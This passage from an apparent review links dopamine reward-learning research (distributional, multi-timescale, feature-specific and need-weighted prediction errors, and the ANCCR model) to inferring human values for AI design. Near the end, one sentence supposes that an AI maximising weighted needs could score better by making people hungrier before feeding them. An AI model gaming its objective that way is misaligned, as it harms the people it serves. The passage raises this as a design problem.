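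A full set of expectiles describes the whole distribution, and even three of them show something about its shape. Suppose another odour precedes 40 µL one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average is again 4 µL, but the three predictors in the table would settle at about 1.4, 4 and 10. The wide gap between 4 and 10 reflects the small chance of a large reward.

### Different responses to the same drop

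Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice. The mice received drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 µL, in random order. For each dopamine neuron, the researchers estimated a reversal point, the drop size at which the neuron's response changes from a dip to a burst. The lowest reversal points fell between the two smallest drop sizes and the highest between the two largest, whereas neurons that all shared one average prediction would also share one reversal point. When the drop was 5 µL, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it. Differences between mice can't explain this, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired significantly above their resting rate and 5 significantly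 below it.

Eshel and colleagues first published these recordings in 2016 and reported that dopamine neurons share a common response function. In the same data, Dabney and colleagues found differences between neurons that held up when they split the trials in half. They measured firing between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the drop, which left out an initial burst that drops of every size produced.

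A stricter test compares two measurements of the same neuron. If a high prediction comes from learning more from good surprises than from bad ones, neurons with high reversal points should also respond more steeply to rewards above that point than to those below it. This pattern appeared across all the mice and within the best-recorded mouse. Dabney and colleagues then searched for a distribution of rewards whose expectiles matched the neurons' reversal points and response slopes. The result resembled the actual mix of drop sizes, though it was more variable when they did not limit the search to the range used in the task.

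Similar patterns appear outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal brain region involved in decisions, while macaques chose between pictures that signalled different chances of reward. Among 41 neurons that carried prediction errors, some were consistently optimistic and others pessimistic. In a second task, in which the pictures' values kept changing, a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises explained the neurons' activity better than a model with a single rate. The study found little evidence of the pattern in the other regions tested, possibly because fewer neurons there carried prediction errors.

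### A certain reward and a gamble

If dopamine neurons teach a distribution of outcomes, the striatum should store one. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested this with the certain and risky odours from the example above, plus odours that were followed by no water. Each outcome had two odours, so the researchers could check that a neuron was responding to the risk and not just to a particular smell.

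The study's preprint reports recordings from 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. Of the variation in average activity between odours, 73% separated odours that predicted water from those that did not, and a further 10% separated the certain odours from the risky ones. When Lowet and colleagues trained a classifier to tell one certain odour from one risky odour, it also worked above chance on the other pair, so the striatum represents risk in a form that carries over between odours. Few individual neurons tracked risk; the information was spread across the population and was strongest in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens.

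To find out whether this depends on dopamine, the researchers injected a toxin into one side of the striatum before training, killing many of the dopamine neurons that project there. They later compared the two sides in five mice. Activity on the damaged side separated water from no water as clearly as on the healthy side, but it separated certain from risky odours less well. This seems to conflict with the view that dopamine's main role is in learning the average reward. But enough dopamine neurons may have survived to support that learning, or the healthy side may have supplied the average through the cortex. Lowet and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that the brain can learn averages without dopamine. The stimulation experiments by Campbell, Pan-Vazquez and their colleagues showed that dopamine can create value signals, but this doesn't rule out the brain having other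 ways to create them.

Lowet and colleagues also propose that D1 neurons become optimistic and D2 neurons pessimistic, because D1 neurons learn mainly from good surprises and D2 neurons mainly from bad ones. In their model, D2 activity falls as the predicted reward rises. If they are right, then for D1 neurons the risky odour should be further from "no water" than the certain odour is (5 against 4 in the table), and for D2 neurons it should be nearer (3 against 4). They imaged 945 D1 neurons in four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons in four others, and found this opposite ordering in the two groups.

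The researchers then used light to excite or silence each type of neuron while mice waited for water. The effects on licking varied across odours much as the model predicted. A version of the model based on quantiles, which generalise the median as expectiles generalise the mean, did about as well, so the experiments don't show exactly which statistics the striatum stores.

### Near and distant rewards

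An average also hides the timing of a reward. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, 4 µL of water after one second and 8 µL after two seconds both have a value of 2. A second predictor with a discount factor of 0.9 gives them values of 3.6 and about 6.5. The ratio between the two predictors depends only on the delay, so together they can reveal both when the water will come and how much there will be. With many discount factors, a learner has many equations of the form

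Vᵢ = Σ γᵢᵗE(rₜ)

and can solve them for the expected reward at each future moment.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons differ in this way. They gave mice water 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds after an odour, with a different odour for each delay. In the preprint, they report that the discount factors of 50 neurons averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At a delay of 3.75 seconds, a neuron one standard deviation above the average would keep about 38% of the reward's value, and a neuron one standard deviation below would keep about 2%. Solving the equations with these discount factors recovered the delays well. For every delay except the shortest, it did better than using a single discount factor.

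This could explain why animals discount steeply at first and then more gently, as the monkeys in Schultz's experiments did. Across the population, a constant discount rate described individual mouse neurons slightly better than a hyperbola did, but the average of discount curves with different constant rates looks like a hyperbola. If half the predictors have a discount factor of 0.9 per second and half have 0.5, the average value they assign to a reward falls by 30% over the first second of delay, but by only about 10% when the delay increases from nine seconds to ten. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already shown in a model that a collection of such learners discounts hyperbolically.

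Forty-three of the neurons were also recorded while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The discount factors from the two tasks correlated at 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a property of the cell, though with a correlation of that size, noise and the task could still account for much of the variation. The corridor results also suggest another explanation for dopamine ramps. When neurons with different discount factors share value estimates, prediction errors rise on the way to the reward in neurons with high discount factors and fall in those with low ones. Of 90 neurons, 53 ramped up and 32 ramped down.

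Margarida Sousa and colleagues studied reward size and delay together in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025). They recorded 43 dopamine neurons in six mice, 29 of them from two animals. Four odours were each followed by the same amount of water, after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, and a fifth was followed after 3 seconds by a variable amount with the same average. Sousa's thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which contains an earlier version of the study, explains that differences in discounting can conceal differences in optimism, because a neuron that discounts steeply responds weakly to any delayed reward, even if it is optimistic about size. After correcting for this, the researchers found that a neuron's response to the fifth odour correlated with its reversal point when the water arrived. The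 neurons therefore carried information about the spread of rewards seconds before the reward, early enough to affect what the animal did.

The team used 450 milliseconds of neural activity after an odour to reconstruct a map of how much water was likely to come and when. On trials where the mice started licking earlier, the predicted time was also earlier. But the map multiplies separate distributions for size and delay, and none of the odours linked the two, for example by preceding either a small drop soon or a big drop later. The experiment therefore can't show whether dopamine neurons represent such links.

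Some evidence also suggests that discounting adjusts to circumstances. In *Many Possible Futures* (2025), the Champalimaud Foundation's account of the study for general readers, co-author Daniel McNamee gives the example of neurons becoming more sensitive to distant rewards when rewards are usually delayed. The published statistics better support the opposite change, in which neurons become less sensitive to distant rewards when delays are shorter. Discount factors fell when the researchers removed the longest delay (p = 0.04), but the expected rise when they removed the shortest delay was not significant (p = 0.3).

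### Other explanations for the differences

Random noise is the simplest alternative, and the split-half tests rule it out as a full explanation. Dabney and colleagues also simulated a more troublesome alternative, in which each neuron adds a constant bias to a shared error and its response levels off for large errors. This produced consistent differences in estimated reversal points even though every simulated neuron had the same true one. But it also predicted that neurons with high reversal points would respond relatively less steeply to good surprises, and the recordings showed the reverse. The match between reversal points and slopes is therefore better evidence for the theory than the spread of reversal points alone.

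Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, start instead from the limit on how fast neurons can fire. Given this limit, a population conveys more information if its members are most sensitive to different parts of the range of rewards. They worked out the best arrangement and found that dopamine neurons in mice and macaques resemble it in several ways. For example, the neurons' responses are steeper when the range of rewards is narrower. The rule that sets each neuron's position in this model closely resembles distributional learning, so the two theories overlap considerably. Both also imply that a neuron's response to a reward depends on the range of rewards the animal is used to, so an observer can't treat that response as a fixed measure of the reward's worth.

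In other models, D1 and D2 neurons have a simpler task. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* models the two pathways as together learning only the mean and spread of rewards. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice*, propose that the pathways emphasise the good and bad outcomes of each action, and that dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the environment. Lowet and colleagues found that only their model and its quantile version predicted every pattern they tested in the striatum. But they mainly compared one fixed reward with one gamble that had the same mean. Comparing gambles with the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions would be a stricter test of whether the brain stores more than the mean and variance.

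The distributional theory also requires specific wiring in the brain. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as broadcasting a single number widely. If the striatum averaged the errors from optimistic and pessimistic neurons, all its predictors would learn the same value. Optimistic dopamine neurons must therefore send their errors mainly to optimistic predictors and receive predictions back from them. Dabney and colleagues showed in simulations that these loops need only be partly separate. Lowet and colleagues suggest that separate loops through D1 and D2 neurons might meet the requirement, but leave finding such loops to future anatomical work.

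In longer tasks, a TD learner uses its next prediction to correct the current one, but an expectile is a summary of possible outcomes, not an outcome itself. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* reports that a learner that treats expectiles as outcomes underestimates the variance, and its predictions soon collapse to a single value. To avoid this, the learner must sample from the distribution that its next predictions describe. Dabney and colleagues suggest that sparse connections between neurons could approximate such samples. The mouse experiments mostly involve one cue followed by one reward, so they hardly test this part of the theory.

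### From a distribution to a preference

Lowet's mice licked just as much in anticipation after the risky odour as after the certain one. Their facial movements, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two odours either, although activity in the striatum did. The mice were not given a choice, and licking mostly reflects how much water they expect, so the result doesn't show that they were indifferent to risk. But striatal activity alone would show only that a mouse represented the two reward distributions differently, not which one it preferred.

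The brain could also learn a distribution for reasons unrelated to risk preference. Distributional learning can at least double the performance of artificial agents, but the agents that Dabney and colleagues simulated still chose actions by the average. They benefited from learning to distinguish more of what they saw. In one simulation, pictures of dogs preceded a reward of −1 or +3 with equal chances, and pictures of birds always preceded +1. Predicting only the average reward did not require telling dogs from birds, because both averaged +1. The distributional learner told them apart, so it adapted faster when dogs began to bring +3 every time.

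A learner needs a rule for weighting outcomes to turn a distribution into a choice. Sousa simulated a foraging mouse that kept its map of likely rewards but changed how much it cared about their size and timing when it became hungry or had less time to forage. It could switch to a better patch without relearning the map. In this model, the map represents the mouse's beliefs about the world, and the weights represent what it wants. An alignment researcher who decoded only a person's map would learn what they expect, which helps in interpreting their choices, but not what they value. The weights can also change quickly. Sousa cites a finding that thirstier monkeys are more averse to risk when the stakes are high.

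A distribution of outcomes, combined with a suitable rule for weighting them, can explain attitudes to risk that an average can't. Suppose someone pays £300 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £20,000, which is an average loss of £200. An observer who considered the whole distribution could see that the person was paying to avoid the worst outcome, whereas one who assumed that people care only about averages would conclude that the person had overestimated the danger or wasted £100. An AI assistant that managed the person's money would need to understand this preference. But economists have long described such preferences without mentioning dopamine, by assuming that each extra pound matters less to someone who has more. To interpret the purchase, the assistant needs to consider the possible outcomes and how the person weighs them, but not whether D1 neurons represent the good ones.

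Several discount factors can similarly explain choices that look inconsistent. Suppose again that two predictors are averaged, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step. A reward of 5 now is worth more than a reward of 8 two steps later, which is valued at about 4.2. When both rewards are five steps further off, the larger one is worth more, at about 1.9 compared with 1.6. With either discount factor alone, the ranking would never change. A smoker who resolves on Monday to refuse Friday's cigarette, and then smokes it, shows the same pattern. With a single discount factor, an observer would have to treat one of these choices as a mistake or suppose that the smoker's values had changed during the week. Several discount factors can explain both choices without any change in values, although they don't show which choice the smoker endorses. The comparison is only an analogy so far, because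 the mouse neurons discount over seconds.

Reading such attitudes directly from the brain would require knowing which neurons were in the sample. A modest reward would look like a disappointment if judged from a single optimistic neuron, but better than expected if judged from a pessimistic neighbour. A discount factor measured in one region also needn't describe the whole animal. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals reflect shorter time horizons in the upper outer striatum than in the ventral striatum. Muller and colleagues found that neurons nearer the front of the anterior cingulate cortex tended to be more optimistic, and suggest that brain scans might detect this arrangement without surgery. Nobody has yet used this arrangement to measure a person's attitude to risk.

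Even a perfect measurement of a person's attitude to risk would not settle whether an AI should respect it. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) connects asymmetric learning from dopamine with disappointment aversion, the economic term for giving extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations. A mouse that chose by a predictor with a τ of 0.25 would value the 2-or-6 µL gamble at 3 µL, and would take a certain 3.5 µL instead. In a person, the same behavior could be a considered preference for safety, which an AI assistant should follow, or a distorted estimate caused by learning too much from bad luck, which the assistant should help to correct. The paper cites evidence from 2004 that people with Parkinson's disease learn more from bad outcomes when they are off their medication and more from good outcomes when they are on it. If τ were one of a person's values, the medication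 would therefore change that person's values.

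## The view that different dopamine neurons carry different signals

In the distributional account, dopamine neurons differ in how optimistic they are, but they all predict the amount of reward. A bigger reward produces a bigger response in every neuron, so ordering a set of rewards by response size would give the same order for every neuron. Dopamine heterogeneity is the finding that the neurons also differ in what they respond to and where they send their signals. Differences in optimism can't explain why one neuron might respond more to juice than to banana while another does the opposite, or why a third might respond to a movement whether or not any reward follows.

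An observer who knows how optimistic each neuron is can correct for it and recover a single quantity. If the neurons carry different signals, the observer must first find out which signals relate to reward.

### Towers in a virtual maze

In the classic experiments, monkeys did little besides wait for juice after a light, so their dopamine neurons had few chances to respond differently from one another. In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) gave mice a harder task. The mice ran along a virtual corridor while towers appeared briefly on the left and right, and earned water by turning at the end towards the side where more towers had appeared. During the task, the researchers recorded more than 300 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area through an implanted lens.

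As the mouse ran, some dopamine neurons responded to its position, others to the direction it was facing, and others to towers on one side. The neurons fell into groups with similar responses, and neighbours were more likely to belong to the same group. But most of them responded similarly when the water arrived. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, also found that single neurons responded to a mix of reward and behaviour, and that responses differed between neurons that project to different parts of the striatum.

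The feature-specific model explains both the variety during the run and the similarity at the end, and it keeps the temporal-difference (TD) rule. It assumes that the brain describes a situation by many features φ, such as position or the current lead in the tower count, and that each feature contributes to the predicted value according to a weight w:

V = Σ wᵢφᵢ

In the simple model, the brain adds up these contributions before they reach the dopamine neurons. In the feature-specific model, each dopamine neuron receives only some of them. With one feature for each of N neurons, the errors are

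δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ(next) − φᵢ(now))

and they add up to the ordinary TD error.

Suppose there are only two neurons, one for position and one for the lead in towers, and γ is 1. Near the end of the corridor, position contributes 0.5 to the predicted value and the lead contributes 0.3. Another tower on the leading side raises the lead's contribution to 0.4, so the lead neuron has an error of 0.1 and the position neuron has none. If the mouse then receives water worth 1, half of that reward counts toward each neuron's error, and the errors are 0 for the position neuron and 0.1 for the lead neuron. If the mouse receives nothing, they are −0.5 and −0.4. The difference between water and no water is therefore 0.5 for both neurons, even though their errors differed when the tower appeared.

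The model also predicts that a neuron that responds to towers on the left should respond more when the left is already ahead, because the tower then makes a correct choice more likely. The modellers found this pattern when they went back to the maze recordings. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* further supports the model. It reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum (the inner part of the upper striatum), which the model predicts because that area receives visual input from the cortex. However, the signal could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain.

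An artificial network trained on the maze shows how a single neuron could mislead an observer. The walls of the virtual corridor had a pattern that repeated every 43 centimetres. The pattern had no bearing on reward, but the network's individual prediction errors repeated with it. Nobody has yet checked whether this happens in mice. An observer who found a dopamine neuron that followed the pattern might wrongly conclude that the mouse found the wall rewarding. Averaging over enough neurons would remove the problem, because in this model the individual errors still add up to a single reward prediction error.

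### Threats and repeated actions

The feature-specific model is best suited to differences between neighbouring neurons. Differences between distant regions can be larger. The best-studied case is the tail of the striatum, its rear part. Several laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats, such as a loud sound or a puff of air, but not to reward. Mice that have lost the dopamine neurons serving this region still shy away from a new or intense stimulus at first but do not keep avoiding it.

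Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, confronted mice with a moving object while they sought a reward. Dopamine in this region promoted avoidance of the object even when this meant losing the reward. An observer who treated every dopamine burst as a positive signal would wrongly conclude that the mice liked the object.

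The same region may also carry an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. The error is a − p, where a is 1 if the animal takes the action and p is the prediction. Suppose a mouse turns left after a high tone when p is 0.5. The error is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the prediction rises to 0.6. If the mouse turns left after the tone again, the error is 0.4 and the prediction rises to 0.68. Each repetition strengthens the association between the tone and the turn, even though the calculation doesn't include reward.

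Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this error in mice that chose a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and hardly responded to the outcome. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not fully explain this. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same movement grew in the tail. In the ventral striatum, the response to the cue fell, as it should if the new sound predicted less reward.

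Artificial stimulation supported this interpretation. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice, but the stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on that trial. Stimulation after the outcome had no such gradual effect, and the mice did not seek out or avoid places where they were stimulated.

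An animal that learned only from action prediction errors would never master the task, because it would keep repeating its early random choices. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only reward prediction errors could master it, but a learner with both kinds of error was faster. Reward first taught the second learner which choice to make, and repetition then made the choice a habit. Mice showed a similar change. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but its effect on choices grew consistently once the mice got more than 65% of trials right.

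The evidence that this signal does not respond to reward depends partly on whether the researchers judged the recording locations correctly. They excluded eight mice whose recordings did show reward responses because they thought the fibres had probably missed the tail, and they imaged six of the brains to check. It is also unclear how action errors fit with the threat signals that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the same mice. They suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons might be responsible.

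Action prediction errors would complicate inferring values from habits. Someone who lights a cigarette with every coffee may do so partly because they have done it before, and an observer who assumed that reward maintains all behaviour would have to invent a reward to explain it. The habit is still evidence of what the person once wanted, since, as Greenstreet and colleagues point out, such associations usually form while an animal repeats actions that it first took to get something it wanted.

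### Learning about things that don't matter

Animals also learn that one event follows another even when neither has any value to them. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) studied this in 14 rats in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D, with no food involved. At first every cue raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. The responses shrank with repetition, as we would expect if they reflected novelty, but they shrank faster for B and D, which another cue predicted. When the researchers reversed the order of the cues for five other rats, the responses to B and D in the accumbens returned at once.

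In an experiment with six more rats, Costa and colleagues swapped the second cues, so that A now led to D and C led to B. The dopamine responses returned, although the swap should not have changed how much reward the rats expected, because both second cues were equally familiar and neither had ever come with food. This result weakens a reply that a defender of the single-error view could make, which is that new sights and sounds are slightly rewarding to rats and dopamine was signalling ordinary errors about this small reward.

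The researchers later paired B with food. Control rats then went to the food port more often during A than during C, although A had never come with food. They had apparently worked out that A leads to B and B leads to food.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps cause such learning. When one cue already predicts an event, animals normally learn little about a second cue presented with it. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* reports that artificially activating dopamine neurons restores this learning, even when the event is neutral. Dopamine neurons also respond to changes in the kind of reward. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when a reward's flavour changed, as well as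 when the rats received extra drops.

These findings are a serious problem for inferring rewards from dopamine. Suppose a neutral cue produces an error of 0.3 and the rat expects no reward before or after it. The equation r = δ + V − γV(next) then gives the cue a reward of 0.3, so surprising facts would all look like things the animal wanted.

### A separate value for each need

A more basic problem for the simple TD model is that a reward's value depends on the body's needs. In a classic experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled a sweet solution and another an unpleasantly salty one. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. The rats immediately began to approach the salt lever. A TD learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt again and found it rewarding.

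Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this by splitting reward into several kinds, such as food, water and salt. The total reward is

r = Σ mᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the amount of each kind and mᵢ is the animal's current need for it. The learner keeps a separate value for each kind and corrects it by the usual TD rule, with a separate error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

The current needs come in when the learner combines these values to make a choice:

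V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

The result is the same as in ordinary TD learning unless the needs change. The total then changes at once, because the learner only has to reweight values it already has.

Suppose a rat has learned that the left door leads to 4 units of food and 1 of water, and the right door leads to 1 of food and 3 of water. When the rat is hungry, food has a weight of 1 and water has a weight of 0.2. When it is thirsty, the weights are swapped.

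| Door | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The rat goes left when hungry and right when thirsty, without new learning. A learner with a single value for each door, trained while hungry, would value the left door at 4.2 and the right at 1.6. When it became thirsty, it would keep going left, and its value for the left door would fall towards 1.8. Because that is still above 1.6, it would never learn to switch unless it sometimes tried the right door at random.

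Measurements of dopamine suggest that needs affect learning as well as choice. In another experiment, after rats ate their fill of one of two foods, their dopamine rose less when the lever for that food appeared, even on the first trial, before they had received any more of it. A larger reward than expected also raised dopamine more if the rats still wanted that food. To account for this, Millidge and colleagues multiply each error, δᵢ, by the current need, mᵢ. A full animal would then learn slowly about food, which some experiments support. But that prediction is hard to reconcile with the salt experiment, in which rats learned where the salt was before they needed it.

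Millidge and colleagues tested the model's main prediction, that dopamine neurons should differ in their sensitivity to different kinds of reward, on another group's recordings of 19 neurons in one monkey. Five pictures signalled different amounts of juice or banana, and the monkey's earlier choices showed how much it liked each. Its two favourites were the largest amounts of juice and banana, so if all the neurons carried the same error signal, those that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other. The two responses were almost uncorrelated. One neuron that was sensitive to the amount of juice fired below its resting rate when the picture signalled the most banana.

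The responses of 7 of the 19 neurons depended significantly on the type of reward. When the researchers shuffled the juice and banana labels 1,000 times, they never found as many. However, all 19 neurons also responded more to rewards the monkey preferred, so they still shared a common signal. Most neurons carried a mixture of food and juice errors, and few came close to carrying only one. In a simulation, a network with such mixtures and random connections still learned the right values. But the data come from one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary.

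The evidence in insects is clearer. Fruit flies have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. These neurons mostly connect with output neurons in their own compartments of the brain, much as the simplest version of the model requires.

Other theories can also explain why preferences change without new learning. A rat might plan by picturing what is behind each door and judging how much it wants that now. Or it might learn how often each situation leads to every other, then attach new rewards to those situations. Millidge and colleagues found that the second method did about as well as theirs in a simulated room with 36 positions, but had to store 1,296 numbers instead of 108. An observer who sees the thirsty rat choose the right-hand door doesn't need to know which explanation is correct, because all three imply that the rat wants water, and only the model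 with a single fixed reward gets this wrong.

### Byrnes's narrow predictors

All these signals could still serve one purpose, which is to help an animal choose what to do. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher introduced earlier, has proposed that some of them have a narrower job. His 2021 essay *Big picture of phasic dopamine* compares three classes of dopamine signal to three ways of marking a test:

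- An overall grade corresponds to a reward prediction error about how well life is going in general, which trains broad decisions such as whether to go out in the rain.
- A grade for each page corresponds to errors about a local reward for one part of the brain. In songbirds, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area project to the system that controls singing, but these are the ones that signal whether the song came out well.
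- The correct answer to a question corresponds to a signal that trains a narrow predictor. A blow to the head shows that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier, so the signal can train a circuit whose only job is to predict when to flinch.

The last of these is supervised learning, in which the learner finds out what it should have done, not just how well it did. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, Byrnes gives the example of a mouth suddenly full of salt. The brainstem can detect from the taste that the mouth should already have been watering, and a dopamine signal could then train a circuit to trigger salivation sooner next time. The amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex might contain dozens or hundreds of such circuits, each with its own dopamine signal.

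If Byrnes is right, a burst of dopamine in one of these circuits might be only a signal to salivate earlier, and an observer would be wrong to count it as reward. The circuits would still affect choices, because in Byrnes's account they predict whether a plan a person is considering will call for salivating, cringing or a faster heartbeat, and the hypothalamus and brainstem use those predictions to judge the plan. Someone designing an AI could also train different parts of it with different signals. Byrnes hoped that some scheme of this kind would help keep a powerful AI under control, but did not know of one that would.

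The evidence for narrow predictors in mammals is thin. Byrnes describes the reasons for believing in them as "all kinda indirect and suggestive", and finds much clearer evidence in fruit flies. One fly neuron triggers an alert response to smells, and a matching dopamine neuron trains it not to fire in response to smells that turn out to be harmless. In January 2023 Byrnes added a notice to his 2021 essay saying that it contained important errors, and he later wrote that practically everything in it about brain anatomy was at least partly wrong. He also no longer knew why he had believed its explanation of how the brain computes reward prediction errors. He still mostly stands by its arguments about why a brain would benefit from several reward signals and from supervised learning.

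### The case for one signal in the nucleus accumbens

The single-error view might still hold for part of the dopamine system. Schultz, whose recordings helped to establish the view, argues in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* that dopamine neurons vary widely in their responses to movement, but that their responses to reward prediction errors are much more uniform and differ in only one parameter. A reward prediction error signal is most likely to dominate in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. In the experiments by Greenstreet and colleagues, dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward prediction errors in most of the tests that distinguished them from the action errors found in the tail of the striatum.

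Some apparent exceptions may come from differences in what the animal has learned. Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, measured dopamine in three parts of the striatum while mice learned which spout to lick after a sound. As the mice improved, the response to the water reward fell in all three parts, as a prediction error should, but the response to the sound did not rise to match. They attribute this to the mice's changing understanding of the task, since mice that simply preferred one spout did not yet connect the sound, their choice and the water.

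Regions could also differ in how quickly they forget. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns and Reinforcement*, simulated learners whose stored values fade slightly at every step. The fading keeps prediction errors from disappearing and, under some conditions, produces the ramps described earlier. If the rate of forgetting changes gradually across the striatum, one kind of error could therefore produce different dopamine patterns in different regions. Kato and Morita acknowledge that they could not find a direct demonstration that the relevant connections decay this way.

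But the accumbens is not uniform. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* describes two studies in which dopamine fibres in its lower part responded to unpleasant events as well as to rewards, which suggests they signal importance rather than goodness. The errors about neutral cues that Costa and colleagues found were also in the accumbens. Much of the evidence for a single signal there comes from optical fibres that measure combined dopamine release from many neurons. In the feature-specific model, the combined signal looks like a single error however much individual neurons differ, so these measurements can't rule out variety among them.

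Whether this variety affects learning depends on how thoroughly the signals mix when they reach the striatum. A single dopamine neuron's branches cover about 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain, a large area for one cell. However, Millidge and colleagues point out that dopamine probably reaches an effective concentration only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where it is released, so neighbouring parts of the striatum could receive different errors. For now, a single error reasonably approximates the average signal in much of the accumbens when an animal is working for one kind of reward. It is a poor approximation for the tail of the striatum, for individual neurons, or when the animal's needs change.

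### Values with shifting weights

If there are several kinds of reward, an observer trying to infer what someone values must find out which kinds there are, how much of each an outcome provides, and how their weights change with the person's state. The observer can learn this only slowly from choices alone. In the example above, the rat prefers the right-hand door whenever its need for water is more than 1.5 times its need for food, so one choice shows only whether the ratio is above or below 1.5. Knowing when the rat last drank would help more than knowing which of its dopamine neurons respond more to water.

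Nobody has a full list of the kinds of human reward. Millidge and colleagues assume that the list covers what matters most for survival and leave its exact contents to future research. The model takes innate drives as given, so it does not explain where each kind of reward comes from.

Because the weights shift, an AI can also misread a temporary need as a lasting preference. A shopping assistant that learned only from requests its user made just before dinner would buy too much food. It would do better to estimate what the user will need during the week, which requires a model of how hunger comes and goes. An assistant that assumed a single fixed reward would treat the user's requests before and after dinner as inconsistent, or average them into a preference the user never has.

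Designers also couldn't simply tell an AI to maximise the weighted sum. If the rat's need for food doubled from 1 to 2, the total value of the left-hand door would rise from 4.2 to 8.2, although the food behind it would be the same. An AI with this goal could therefore score better by making people hungrier before feeding them. To prevent this, the designers would need a rule for which changes in a person's needs the AI may cause, and the model doesn't include one.

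It also doesn't establish which weights represent the person's values. A smoker may give nicotine a high weight during withdrawal and a low one just after a cigarette. Most smokers want to quit, so the low weight may better reflect their values. But an assistant that discounted every weight raised by a temporary state would also discount a thirsty person's request for water.

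## The view that dopamine supports looking back for causes

The accounts so far disagree about how many signals dopamine carries, but nearly all of them describe an animal that predicts what will come next and corrects the prediction when it is wrong. Vijay Namboodiri, the critic of the single-error view, thinks animals mostly learn by looking back from an outcome to its cause. In The Transmitter, he gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. They decide the restaurant is the likely cause and avoid it from then on, without needing to have predicted anything about it beforehand.

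Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), the rival model from Namboodiri's laboratory. The model matters to the study of human values mainly because it makes different predictions about when an attachment or an aversion forms, how long it lasts and what makes it fade.

### From a reward back to its cause

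The prospective association between a cue and a reward is the share of cues that are followed by the reward, and the retrospective association is the share of rewards that come after the cue. Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. The prospective association is 10%. The retrospective association is 100% because every drop came after a tone, so the tone is a strong clue to where the sugar comes from even though sugar rarely follows it.

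ANCCR learns from this experience as follows:

1. Something meaningful happens. Some events, such as food or a shock, are innately meaningful, and others become meaningful once the animal learns that they lead to something that is. Dopamine marks the event as one whose causes are worth learning.
2. The animal searches its memory for what came before. In the model, each event leaves a trace that fades with time, so a tone three seconds ago counts for more than a tone a minute ago.
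3. The animal updates the retrospective association. The model compares the strength of the tone's trace when sugar arrives with its average strength at all times. A fan that hums all day comes before every reward, but it is just as present when no reward arrives, so it gets no credit.
4. Bayes' rule turns the retrospective association into a prediction:

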